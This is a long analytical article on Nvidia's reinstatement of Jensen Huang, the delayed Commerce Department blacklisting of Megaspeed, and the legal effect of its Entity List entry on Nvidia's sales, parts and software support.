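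Administration officials spent the weekend working out a strategy and gave the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. On Sunday, Trump wrote on Truth Social that reinstating Huang "would be the best thing for the company" and for the country (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The board reportedly met that night. Semafor, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that Trump joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang.

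Nvidia announced Huang's reinstatement on Monday morning. Moments earlier, Trump had told a PBS correspondent that Huang was "back where he should be". When she asked what he meant, he said Huang would be back soon, "hopefully". The White House communications director, Steven Cheung, told Newsweek that Trump was "totally involved" in the reinstatement. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed a few hours after Nvidia's announcement.

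Presidents may give companies their opinions, and many have, but Trump did so while the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into Nvidia's former customer. He had also said two weeks earlier that the FBI was "looking into" a matter involving Nvidia's chief executive. The government also has money at stake because, as Bomey and Curi note, Trump negotiated a deal for the United States to receive 25% of Nvidia's revenue from selling less advanced chips to China.

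### The board's two reasons

Nvidia gave two reasons for the reversal. After a series of meetings with Huang, the board was "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang’s candor and ability to lead". It had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made it confident that his return posed no national security risk. Jones added that Huang was the right person for the job and that bringing him back served stockholders, employees, partners and customers.

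The first ground is hard to assess because the board has not published what Huang told it. Teter takes a different view of Huang's candour. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he testified that he had "personal feelings" about the reinstatement, partly because he believes Huang withheld information from him. Both the board and Teter could be right. Huang may have kept things from Teter, his general counsel, in 2025 and told the directors everything in November 2026, when he had little left to hide and wanted his job back.

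If the board did accept that Huang had been candid, it must have got clearer answers than Congress did. Eight days after the vote, he told House members that he could not recall or did not know basic facts about Megaspeed. Kim's team can now compare what he told the directors in private with the full transcript, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP released on 4 December.

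#### What the government told the directors

Nvidia did not identify the officials who gave the input or describe the information behind it. Most of what is known comes from Trump. According to Orton, he said the attorney general had confirmed that officials had no evidence of Huang breaking the law and that bringing him back would not endanger national security. *Trump Applauds NVIDIA’s Decision to Reinstate Jensen Huang* (Lee, 2026) quotes Trump as saying the government had "no reason to believe" there was any such risk.

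This is Trump's account of the attorney general's view, and it covers both whether Huang broke the law, which is a matter for prosecutors, and whether he is a security risk. The second question depends on things that may be legal, such as whom he confides in, so a finding of no unlawful conduct would not settle it.

The board also used stronger wording with shareholders. Someone can have "no reason to believe" there is a risk before they have finished looking for one, and Trump told CNBC that the assurances held "at least with everything we know". The board told shareholders it was confident that the reinstatement "poses no national security risk". It may have seen more than Trump described, but if it did not, it presented an interim view as a conclusion.

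The directors had a reasonable case for relying on the government. Intelligence agencies know far more than a company does about what Chinese spies have been doing, and no law firm can search their files. If officials at the highest level say they see no risk, a board would need a good reason to disagree. But the same government had reportedly suspected Alice Huang while Jensen Huang was still seeing her and, by his account, had never warned him.

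#### Legal cover

Lipton thinks the assurances mattered mainly because they protected the directors, and that the reinstatement became inevitable once the board was clearly no longer legally vulnerable. Trump told CNBC that the board "did ask for assurance on the national security threat". This fits her explanation, but a board worried only about security would have asked for the same thing.

Rogelberg goes further and suggests that Trump meant a guarantee that the directors would be exempt from liability. Trump's words do not support that, and a president has no power to stop shareholders from suing a board. The assurances can still help in court as evidence that the directors asked the right people before acting. They are less useful against a claim about what the board missed before November 2026.

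Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, had a simpler explanation, that the board "knew it had no choice". Nvidia's shares rose by roughly a third on the day. Jones and Seawell together held stock worth $1.86 billion in June, according to Stanciuc, and at that valuation a 30% rise would be worth about $560 million. Two of the directors who judged Huang's candour therefore had a large financial stake in the outcome. This doesn't prove bad faith, since other shareholders gained in the same proportion and directors are supposed to care about the company's value.

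### Reinstating him before the inquiry ended

Lawmakers in both parties criticised Huang's reinstatement, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (2026). The main objection is that the board declared that he posed no security risk before its own inquiry had reported. The board had set up the inquiry fifteen days earlier, on 8 November, to find out whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him and what harm that might have done.

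The board replies that the investigation "will proceed to conclusion" and that Huang supports it and will cooperate. It could also argue that the investigation is largely about the past, including whether Huang gave anything away, while his reinstatement depended on whether he is a danger now. Such an investigation can take many months, and the directors may have judged that Nvidia could not wait that long for a permanent chief executive.

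However, his return makes the investigation harder. Many of the people Kim's team needs to interview now work for Huang again, including Teter, who has testified that he has questions about Huang's motives. An employee with something damaging to report has to consider the chance that Huang will find out and still be in charge next year. Huang is also a director again, though he is not on the committee that oversees the investigation.

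The directors have also made their own position harder. If Kim finds that Huang misled them, they will have to remove a man they unanimously declared candid, over the objections of the president who campaigned for him. The board could have avoided some of this by letting Huang advise Kress while the inquiry ran, or by bringing him back on condition that he stay out of decisions about China and export controls. Nvidia has not announced any such condition.

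Accounts of what the inquiry covers also differ. Trump urged Nvidia to continue its "thorough internal investigation" of compliance with export controls, and Barua describes the Wachtell inquiry as an examination of the relationship with Megaspeed. The board has defined it as an inquiry into reports that foreign intelligence targeted Huang. On 8 November the board promised to examine "all available information", which would let Kim investigate chip sales if he chose. But a report limited to the intelligence question could leave out how 50,000 chips came to be missing from a count that Nvidia gave to officials.

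### The new committee

The National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee is a permanent board committee that oversees Nvidia's national security policies, export compliance and trade risks. Nvidia announced it on 17 November with three members, all independent directors.

Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it. She is a lawyer by training who also chairs the audit committee of the drug company Pfizer and sits on its regulatory and compliance committee, according to Nvidia. She has had much less time to grow close to Huang than the directors who joined in the 1990s, although he welcomed her appointment warmly. The other members are Neal and John Dabiri, an engineering professor at the California Institute of Technology. If the Financial Times' sources were right that Neal would lead the inquiry into Huang, Neal may be investigating the company's past conduct while overseeing its current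 controls.

The committee will meet at least four times a year, partly in executive session, without Nvidia's managers present. It can hire its own experts in law, national security and trade compliance, and by 23 November it was hiring a law firm with national security experience.

The biggest change is that Nvidia's existing National Security Team and Global Trade Compliance Team now report directly to the committee. By Huang's account, export compliance had been Teter's job. If inspectors again find a customer unwilling to open its boxes, they can tell the directors without going through anyone who has a reason to keep it quiet.

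The two teams also report to the chief executive for day-to-day operations. That was Kress when Nvidia announced the arrangement, but she has since gone back to being only finance chief, and the company has not said whether the reporting line has changed. If it has not, the staff who check Nvidia's customers now take daily direction from Huang, whose affair with an executive of one of those customers was part of the reason for creating the committee.

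Nvidia's announcement also gives the committee oversight but mentions no power to block a sale. Quarterly meetings are too infrequent for such decisions. Megaspeed made most of its known purchases in six weeks, which could easily fall between two meetings. To act in time, the committee will need staff to alert it and will have to meet at short notice.

### The chief compliance officer

Nvidia has never had a chief compliance officer, according to Rogelberg. On 23 November it said it would create the post to oversee compliance across the company. The officer will report to the board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee, which makes it harder for a chief executive to hide bad news or punish the person who raises it.

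It also splits the work between two committees. The trade compliance team reports to Johnson's committee, while the officer who oversees all compliance reports to the other. This could give the board two independent views of the same problem, or each committee could assume that the other was dealing with it. Nvidia has not yet explained how the committees will divide a case like Megaspeed, which involved both an export risk and a personal conflict of interest.

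A compliance officer would have given Huang an obvious person to tell about Alice Huang in 2024, though he could also have told Teter or the directors. Staff who noticed something could have gone to the officer too, and an officer who reported to the board would have been better placed than most Nvidia employees to ask the chief executive an awkward question. Nvidia was only beginning to look for candidates on the day it reinstated Huang.

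## Why the Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed sooner

American officials visited Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not blacklist the company until 17 months later. The best-supported explanation is that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not want to antagonise China. President Trump has said so publicly, and unnamed officials had already told reporters much the same. The Justice Department's criminal investigation may also have slowed the decision. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted Commerce officials about the case in the summer of 2025, but there is no public evidence that he persuaded them to keep Megaspeed off the Entity List.

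### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee, made up of the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments, decides which companies to blacklist. Any member agency can propose a company to the committee's chair, a Commerce official, who sends the proposal to the other members. The committee must vote within 30 days unless its members unanimously agree to postpone. A majority is enough to add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out these rules in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* of the US export regulations.

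An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the cabinet-level Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the president. A proposal also moves up a level if the members do not reach a majority by the deadline. Commerce chairs both the committee and the board. After a final decision, BIS drafts the rule and can publish it without further review by the other departments.

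The other departments can therefore outvote Commerce, but Commerce can delay them. The 30 days begin only when the chair sends out the proposal, and the regulation sets no deadline for sending it or for drafting the rule after a vote.

The committee had blacklisted companies for risk alone before it listed Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), which took effect that September, added 32 entities. The committee said four of them, all related Chinese companies, posed a risk of evading export controls and diverting goods to blacklisted parties. It gave much the same reason for listing Megaspeed 14 months later.

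The committee can also notify a party by letter instead of publishing a rule. BIS uses such letters to tell exporters that they need a licence for particular sales, and it restricted Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China this way in April 2025. Letters to Nvidia and Aivres, Megaspeed's main supplier, could have stopped new shipments without a public announcement for Beijing to object to. BIS apparently did not send Nvidia one in time for the November 2025 delivery, since Nvidia said that month that officials had told it there was no need to cut Megaspeed off.

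### The American investigation

The main official account of the inquiry is the joint statement that the Commerce and Justice Departments issued in November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. It requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and in June BIS agents carried out the end-use check with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

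The statement gives no date for that handover, but it probably happened in August or September 2025, because BIS agents were still handling the case when Teter reportedly emailed them in August, and Singapore's police have been asking the Justice Department and the FBI for help since September. Singapore and the United States have since committed to discussing Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

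The two departments said they wanted to correct "inaccurate information" in the press, but did not identify the reports they meant. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, points out that they announced no charges and gave no number or value for the chips involved. They also did not explain why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. Instead, they cited their record against smugglers, saying that under Trump prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations.

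A criminal case can be a good reason to delay a listing. Prosecutors may not want a suspect to learn what the government knows, or to start moving equipment and deleting records. But Megaspeed had known since the June 2025 check that American officials were interested in it. The committee also added Megaspeed to the list while the criminal case was still open, so the case did not rule out a listing. Prosecutors may still have asked Commerce to wait until they had secured their evidence.

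The delay probably mattered most for the 17,544 GB300 chips that reached Malaysia in November 2025. If Commerce had circulated a proposal straight after the June 2025 check, the committee could have voted by the end of July. Exporters would then have needed a licence for those chips, and BIS would probably have refused it. The delivery was about 13% of the 136,000 GPUs that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported. Megaspeed had made most of its purchases by mid-May, before the check, so Commerce could have stopped those only by acting on its earlier suspicions.

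### Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials

On 9 November 2026 the New York Times reported that Commerce had stopped its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer contacted the agents running it. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account. BIS agents had spent months on the case when Teter emailed them in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler replied that they should keep following procedure strictly. Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

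Accounts of the same report differ on who stopped the inquiry. Curi and Caputo (2026), in the Axios article *Scoop*, say the newspaper reported that Kessler stopped it abruptly after Nvidia intervened. But Stanciuc and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) say Commerce paused it at the Justice Department's request. Their version fits better with the joint statement, in which the Justice Department takes over the criminal case.

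Teter's email may still have contributed to the pause, if prosecutors worried that it had tainted Commerce's work. But the result was hardly a favour to Megaspeed or Nvidia, because criminal prosecutors, unlike BIS, can seek prison sentences.

Commerce officials said that Kessler had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the inquiry, 黃 reports. He could still have let Teter write to them. He might have told Teter to take his questions to the agents only to avoid discussing a live case himself. But a lawyer who tells investigators that their boss approved his contacting them puts pressure on them, even if he doesn't mean to. Kessler's reply to the agents should settle part of this if Congress obtains it.

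#### The call about Alice Huang

Bloomberg, as summarised by Stanciuc, reported a second contact in late summer 2025, when Teter called Kessler to ask whether BIS had a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. "Detention" probably refers to the police taking her passport, which kept her from leaving the country. They took it on the day of the BIS check, so Teter had reason to wonder whether the Americans had asked them to, although Singapore says it was running its own investigation.

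The call shows that Teter, Nvidia's most senior lawyer, knew about her situation and could raise it directly with Kessler, the head of BIS. It does not show that Teter asked Kessler to help her, or that Kessler did anything. If Teter wanted help for her, the call achieved little, because Singapore kept her passport until February 2026.

Teter's likely reasons for calling depend partly on whether Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June or October 2025. If it was October, he was calling about an executive of a current customer, and a careful lawyer would want to know whether American investigators were pursuing her. If it was June, Nvidia had already cut off her company but still had reason to follow the case, since Commerce had asked for Nvidia's sales records. Teter has also not ruled out that Jensen Huang wanted him to engage with officials as a favour to her.

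Nvidia asked the government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off. That would be an ordinary reason for its lawyer to contact BIS, but it is unclear whom Nvidia asked or when.

Teter reportedly played down her importance in a call with a White House official in about August 2026. Several departments already wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, and his remark could have weakened their case. But he reportedly also said on the call that Nvidia had stopped doing business with the company, so he may not have been trying to protect it. As reported, none of these contacts was a request to keep Megaspeed off the Entity List.

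### Bessent and Lutnick

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce on 13 November 2026, the day after Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation. He told CNBC that four agencies had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, but "Commerce has the pen", according to *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026). He said anyone wanting to know more would have to ask Commerce about its "internal processes".

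| Agency | Place on the committee | Position on listing Megaspeed, according to Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Chair | Had not acted |
| State | Member | In favour |
| Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War | Member | In favour |
| Energy | Member | Not mentioned |
| Treasury | Member where appropriate | In favour |
| US Trade Representative | None | In favour |

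On these figures, Bessent's side could have won a vote. State, Defense and the Treasury would have had three of five votes if the Treasury took part. Without the Treasury, State and Defense would have had two of four, which is not a majority, and the proposal would have moved up to the Advisory Committee unless Energy joined them. In *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, Rogelberg (2026) says that only Commerce could restrict Megaspeed. That overstates Commerce's formal authority, though it did control when the process started and who drafted the rule.

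It is unclear why the other departments did not force a decision. They may have supported a listing in meetings without making a formal proposal, or made one that the chair did not circulate. They may also have expected to lose if the dispute reached Trump, who was trying to keep relations with China steady.

#### The reported confrontation

Curi and Caputo reported that Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, and asked why Megaspeed was not on the list. According to a source briefed on the meeting, Lutnick said he did not know and would look into it. But Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer said, "Secretary Bessent and Secretary Lutnick had no such conversation."

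*Trump Officials Clashed Over Firm at Heart of Nvidia Affair* (Swanson and Mickle, 2026), a New York Times story, also reports the exchange. In its account, Lutnick answered that Commerce could now move quickly to restrict Megaspeed. He could have said both things, but this version makes him sound much better prepared. Reports from two news organisations are better evidence than a report from one, unless both spoke to the same people. Both relied on anonymous sources who had been briefed on the exchange, and some may have wanted to damage Lutnick. He and Bessent had both sought the job of Treasury secretary and had since clashed over trade.

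The disagreement began before that meeting. Curi and Caputo's sources say White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick and his advisers to act since the autumn of 2025. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Lutnick about Megaspeed that October. In May 2026, before a trip to China, Lutnick and other officials received an intelligence memo overseen by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, which one source says described the problems with Megaspeed. If these accounts are right, Lutnick had ample warning long before the affair became public.

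Kessler also received repeated warnings at meetings of deputy cabinet officials, and reportedly answered, "That's a decision for the secretary." The decision was formally the committee's, but a Commerce official chairs it, and few officials in that position would push through a listing the secretary opposed.

### Trump's explanation

Trump defended Lutnick in mid-November, before leaving for summits in Asia. He said he understood both sides and that Lutnick was simply being careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Curi and Caputo's unnamed sources had given a harsher version of the same explanation. They said Lutnick had spent a year "undoing" other officials' efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable because he feared escalating the trade war.

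Commerce's treatment of other companies supports this. By 11 November 2026, it had added no companies to the Entity List for more than a year, according to Curi and Caputo's review of the Federal Register. They also cite a report that the administration had held off blacklisting DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and more than 100 firms that it considered security risks. Nvidia's lobbying for one customer could not explain such a broad freeze, although Nvidia may have welcomed it.

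This caution is lawful because the committee can consider foreign policy as well as national security. It is less clear why Megaspeed had to wait along with companies based in China. Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, is registered in Singapore, so Washington could have presented the listing as a measure against smuggling in Southeast Asia. But much of Megaspeed's computing power went to Chinese customers, and investigators were still trying to establish who ultimately owned the company, so Beijing might have seen the listing as aimed at China anyway.

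Commerce then moved fast, filing the rule 18 days after the reported confrontation and 15 days after Jensen Huang admitted to an affair. Bot Mutiny reports that the rule credits the End-User Review Committee with the decision. The committee also listed Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Listing both companies was more likely to offend Beijing than listing Megaspeed alone, so the risk of upsetting China remained, but doing nothing had become much more politically damaging. Trump may also have wanted to get through the summits first. BIS filed the rule three days after he said he had discussed Jensen Huang with China's president, Xi Jinping.

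By the time Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed, it was no longer the only department drafting export policy. The week before, it had announced new limits on chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written them.

### The Ricketts bill

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the MEGA Act on 17 November 2026. The bill would have required Commerce to decide within 30 days whether to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, and would have imposed interim restrictions on the company, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service.

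The existing rules gave the committee 30 days to vote, but only after the chair had circulated a proposal. Commerce would have found it much harder to avoid a statutory deadline by not circulating one. The bill would not have forced Commerce to approve a listing, but its interim restrictions would have applied to Megaspeed while officials delayed a decision. Previously, the company could keep buying chips during any delay.

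Senators were worried about slow listings before the scandal. In June 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed faster decisions on all additions to and removals from the Entity List, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026). Ricketts's bill covered only one company, so it was easier for other lawmakers to understand and harder for Commerce to ignore.

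BIS filed the Megaspeed rule six days after Ricketts introduced his bill, before Congress could compel Commerce to act. Ricketts welcomed the listing but said that Commerce "still needs to explain to Congress why this took so long" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

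## What the blacklisting forbids and what it means for Nvidia

Since 23 November 2026, anyone who wants to send Megaspeed goods, software or technology covered by American export rules has needed a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. Nvidia loses few sales because it had already cut Megaspeed off in 2025. The listing matters more for Nvidia's hardware partners, at least one of which probably kept supplying Megaspeed after the cutoff, and for the upkeep of the servers Megaspeed already owns. BIS left out a provision that would have closed some gaps, but a former American official exaggerates in arguing that the listing has no effect at all on Nvidia's chips.

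### The rule and the seven companies

BIS issued the listing as a final rule without first asking for public comment. The rule took effect on 23 November, when the Federal Register made the text available for inspection, two days before official publication, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026).

The licence requirement covers "all items subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. That includes ordinary cables and cooling equipment as well as advanced chips. It also applies to goods already outside the United States if someone sends them to a listed company from a third country or transfers them to one within the same country. BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it will refuse them unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve.

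BIS listed all seven companies for the same reason, a risk of "diversion of advanced computing commodities to unauthorized end uses or end users", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. The rule does not describe any particular shipment or explain how the companies are connected, but their names and addresses give some indication of the connections.

| Company | Country in the rule | Connection with Megaspeed |
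|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The main company |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Shares Megaspeed's name and all three of Speedmatrix's addresses |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Shares Megaspeed's name and its former name, 7Road International |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Has a unit numbered next to Speedmatrix's in the same shopping mall |
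| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | None given |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore | Customer, owned by Alibaba |

Reuters and Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identify Apex as a subsidiary of Alibaba. Stanciuc is therefore wrong to describe all six of the other companies as Megaspeed's affiliates, as is Shilov (2026) in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The difference matters because affiliates normally share an owner. If Megaspeed and Apex had the same ultimate parent, that parent would be Chinese, and suppliers would have needed a licence from late 2023 to sell Megaspeed advanced chips. Nothing in the rule supports that conclusion.

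Apex already needed a licence for advanced chips under the 2023 rules on Chinese-owned companies, which BIS has since clarified in guidance, according to Quartz (2026). The listing extends that requirement to all other items covered by the regulations. Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and says it will take legal action, according to 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026). Alibaba may struggle in court because the 2018 law behind the Entity List exempts these decisions from most of the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency. Apex can also ask the committee that listed it for removal, which requires a unanimous vote.

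BIS listed PT Megaspeed under Malaysia, but it is very probably the Indonesian subsidiary whose imports Reuters found in shipping records, since "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. Malaysia's trade ministry reportedly objects that its records list only MSFusion and Speedmatrix as Malaysian companies and contain no sign of PT Megaspeed running or renting data-centre space there. BIS may have relied on the addresses, which are all in Malaysia. An exporter that checks customers by name should still find the company, but one that searches only the Indonesian entries could miss it.

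#### Companies that the rule does not name

The listing does not automatically cover Megaspeed's other subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending each listing to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, then suspended it in November 2025 (BIS, 2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027.

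Until then, a supplier can generally sell to an unlisted Megaspeed subsidiary, provided it does not know that a listed company will receive or use the goods. If the ownership rule returns in January, it will cover only companies that Megaspeed owns. It will not cover the other businesses of Tan Yong Pong, whose company holds Megaspeed's shares, because BIS has not listed him or that company. Nvidia's own ban may be wider, since its general counsel testified that it had blocked companies in Alice Huang's network.

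### The missing footnote

Chris McGuire, the former official, wrote on X that the listing "has ZERO effect!", according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026). He argues that Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and that BIS did not apply the provision that would extend the listing to products made abroad. Whether he is right depends on when American rules apply to foreign products.

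Goods are subject to the EAR if they are in the United States, are of American origin, or are foreign-made but contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25%. A GPU shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia can meet none of these conditions, even though an American company designed it.

The foreign direct product rule gives Washington another way to claim authority over such a chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's GPUs, uses American technology and production machines. If a factory depends on a machine made with certain American technology, the rule can treat the factory's chips as products of that technology and therefore subject to the EAR. The rule has several versions, each of which applies only to certain products, destinations or buyers.

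McGuire means the version known as footnote 4, after the note that BIS puts beside a company's entry on the Entity List. The footnote makes a chip produced abroad with the specified American technology subject to the EAR when the marked company is the buyer, recipient or end user. It also covers some chips made for products that the company has ordered. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes an earlier use of it against two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, needed a licence before sending them any chips.

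The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has applied footnote 4 to companies in Singapore too. An earlier rule listed 16 companies connected with advanced computing, two of them in Singapore. BIS gave them the same terms as Megaspeed, a licence requirement for all items and a presumption of denial, and also added footnote 4, which extends those terms to foreign-made products. McGuire says BIS added the footnote for every other Chinese company that it listed over access to AI chips. His comparison assumes that Megaspeed, which is registered in Singapore, is Chinese-owned, which investigators have not publicly established.

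#### What the listing reaches without it

McGuire's claim is too strong for the route Megaspeed is known to have used most. Megaspeed's main supplier, Aivres, is in California, and anything leaving the United States is subject to the EAR, wherever its chips come from. Aivres therefore needs a licence to send Megaspeed a server from California, with or without the footnote.

Whether chips shipped from Taiwan need a licence depends on another rule, which took effect four days before the listing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced semiconductors to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. McGuire accepts that the rule already imposes a licence requirement on chips going to Malaysia, and he prefers countrywide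 rules to "playing whack-a-mole with Entity Listings".

The listing should make that requirement stricter for Megaspeed. 日本時事新聞 reports that BIS considers applications under the five-country rule case by case. But once an advanced chip is subject to the EAR because of its destination, the exporter also has to check who will receive it, and applications to supply Megaspeed face a presumption of denial. Even on McGuire's reading, a supplier cannot lawfully ship a Blackwell rack to Megaspeed in Malaysia without permission.

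| Shipment to Megaspeed | Licence needed without footnote 4? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any server sent from California | Yes | It leaves from the United States |
| Advanced GPUs sent from Taiwan to Malaysia | Yes | The five-country rule covers them |
| Advanced GPUs sent from Taiwan to Japan | Probably not, unless Megaspeed's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China | The five-country rule does not cover Japan |
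| Weaker GPUs sent from Taiwan to Malaysia | Probably not | They fall below the performance threshold |

The last row shows the possible loophole for lower-performance chips that Shilov's headline mentions. Megaspeed could buy GPUs too weak to fall under the advanced-chip rules, along with foreign-made processors and networking equipment. Those would be a poor substitute for Blackwell racks in training the largest models, but a cloud company can still rent them to customers running smaller models. Megaspeed is not known to have a data centre in Japan, so the loophole there is theoretical for now.

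Leaving out the footnote also makes the restrictions on Megaspeed less secure. The five-country rule is interim and still open to comment from companies, and BIS could later narrow it or drop a country. The footnote would have kept Taiwan-made chips away from Megaspeed even if BIS made those changes. Adding the footnote now would be harder than including it at the start, because it would take a unanimous vote.

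McGuire suggests that Commerce either made a drafting error or deliberately weakened the rule, but says he does not know why it would have wanted to weaken it. BIS may also have thought the footnote unnecessary because its rules already covered advanced chips wherever they are made. That is reasonable for new chips going to Megaspeed's present sites, but it does not explain why BIS gave Megaspeed more lenient terms than it gave the Sophgo group, one of the Chinese chip businesses in the earlier rule.

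### What changes for Nvidia

#### New chips

Nvidia had already banned sales to Megaspeed, so the listing costs it almost nothing in direct sales. The main change is that Nvidia can no longer lift that ban on its own, since sending Megaspeed a covered chip without a licence would now break the law.

The listing may also stop some sales that Nvidia still allowed, since there is no public evidence that it had blocked MSFusion, Swiftdata or Apex. Nvidia now has to check every order for all seven names. The listing does not make Nvidia's sales before 23 November illegal, so prosecutors looking at earlier shipments still have to rely on the rules that applied at the time.

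#### Sales through hardware partners

The listing is most useful here because the Entity List is public and exporters are expected to check it before they ship. Aivres may not have known of Nvidia's ban in 2025, but it cannot use ignorance of the listing as an excuse now.

The restriction depends more on the product than on the seller's nationality, although *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes it as a ban on American companies selling technology to Megaspeed without a licence. It also binds foreign server makers when their products are subject to American rules. A Taiwanese company, for example, needs a licence to send Megaspeed an advanced Nvidia server in Malaysia, while an American company may be free to sell it some weaker equipment made and stored abroad.

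Nvidia also has a new reason to ask its partners where their servers are going. The listing makes it easier to prove that Nvidia knew of a partner's violation, because a salesperson who sees Megaspeed's name on an order cannot plausibly treat the company as an ordinary customer.

#### Spare parts

Nvidia may have to stop sending Megaspeed replacement parts. Commerce had allowed those shipments, and they are the clearest example of business that continued under Nvidia's ban but now needs a licence. The form of Commerce's permission is unclear. If BIS issued a formal licence, it may remain valid until it expires or BIS withdraws it. If officials only told Nvidia that it didn't need a licence, that advice has not been sufficient since 23 November.

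The listing also removes most licence exceptions, which let exporters send some goods without applying for a licence. Megaspeed could send a faulty part to the United States for repair, but Nvidia would need a licence to send it back, because returning a repaired part counts as an export.

BIS made a temporary allowance for goods already in transit. A supplier can complete a shipment if it previously needed no licence, was aboard a carrier under a genuine order on 23 November, and arrives by 23 December. This probably helps with parts more than with advanced GPUs, most of which already needed a licence under the five-country rule.

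#### Software updates and support

Software that Nvidia writes in the United States is subject to American export rules wherever the customer is, so the footnote dispute hardly matters for it. A download counts as an export, so Nvidia would need a licence to provide Megaspeed with paid software or customer-only updates.

The regulations do not cover software that anyone can freely obtain, so Megaspeed can probably keep downloading Nvidia's public drivers. Its servers will not stop working because of the listing. But large racks also need updates to their firmware and management systems, and Megaspeed may find it harder to fix faults or security problems without the versions reserved for customers.

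A similar distinction applies to technical support. An Nvidia engineer can direct Megaspeed to a published manual, but explaining how to repair a rack using information that Nvidia has not published is a transfer of technology, even over the phone, and would generally need a licence. Nvidia's support staff therefore need to know the rule as much as its shipping department does.

#### Cloud Partner status

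Nvidia still called Megaspeed a Cloud Partner in its directory after the blacklisting, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. The Entity List does not forbid this, and the entry may be out of date.

Many of the benefits of the status, including non-public software and technical help, could now require a licence. The badge itself may still help Megaspeed attract customers and lenders. Nvidia can withdraw it without anyone's approval, and leaving it in place gives lawmakers an easy example of poor coordination inside the company.

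### The chips Megaspeed already owns

The Entity List is an export control, unlike the Treasury's main sanctions list, which can freeze a company's assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. Megaspeed can still own and run its servers and rent them to customers, though the new rules on remote access may limit which customers it can serve.

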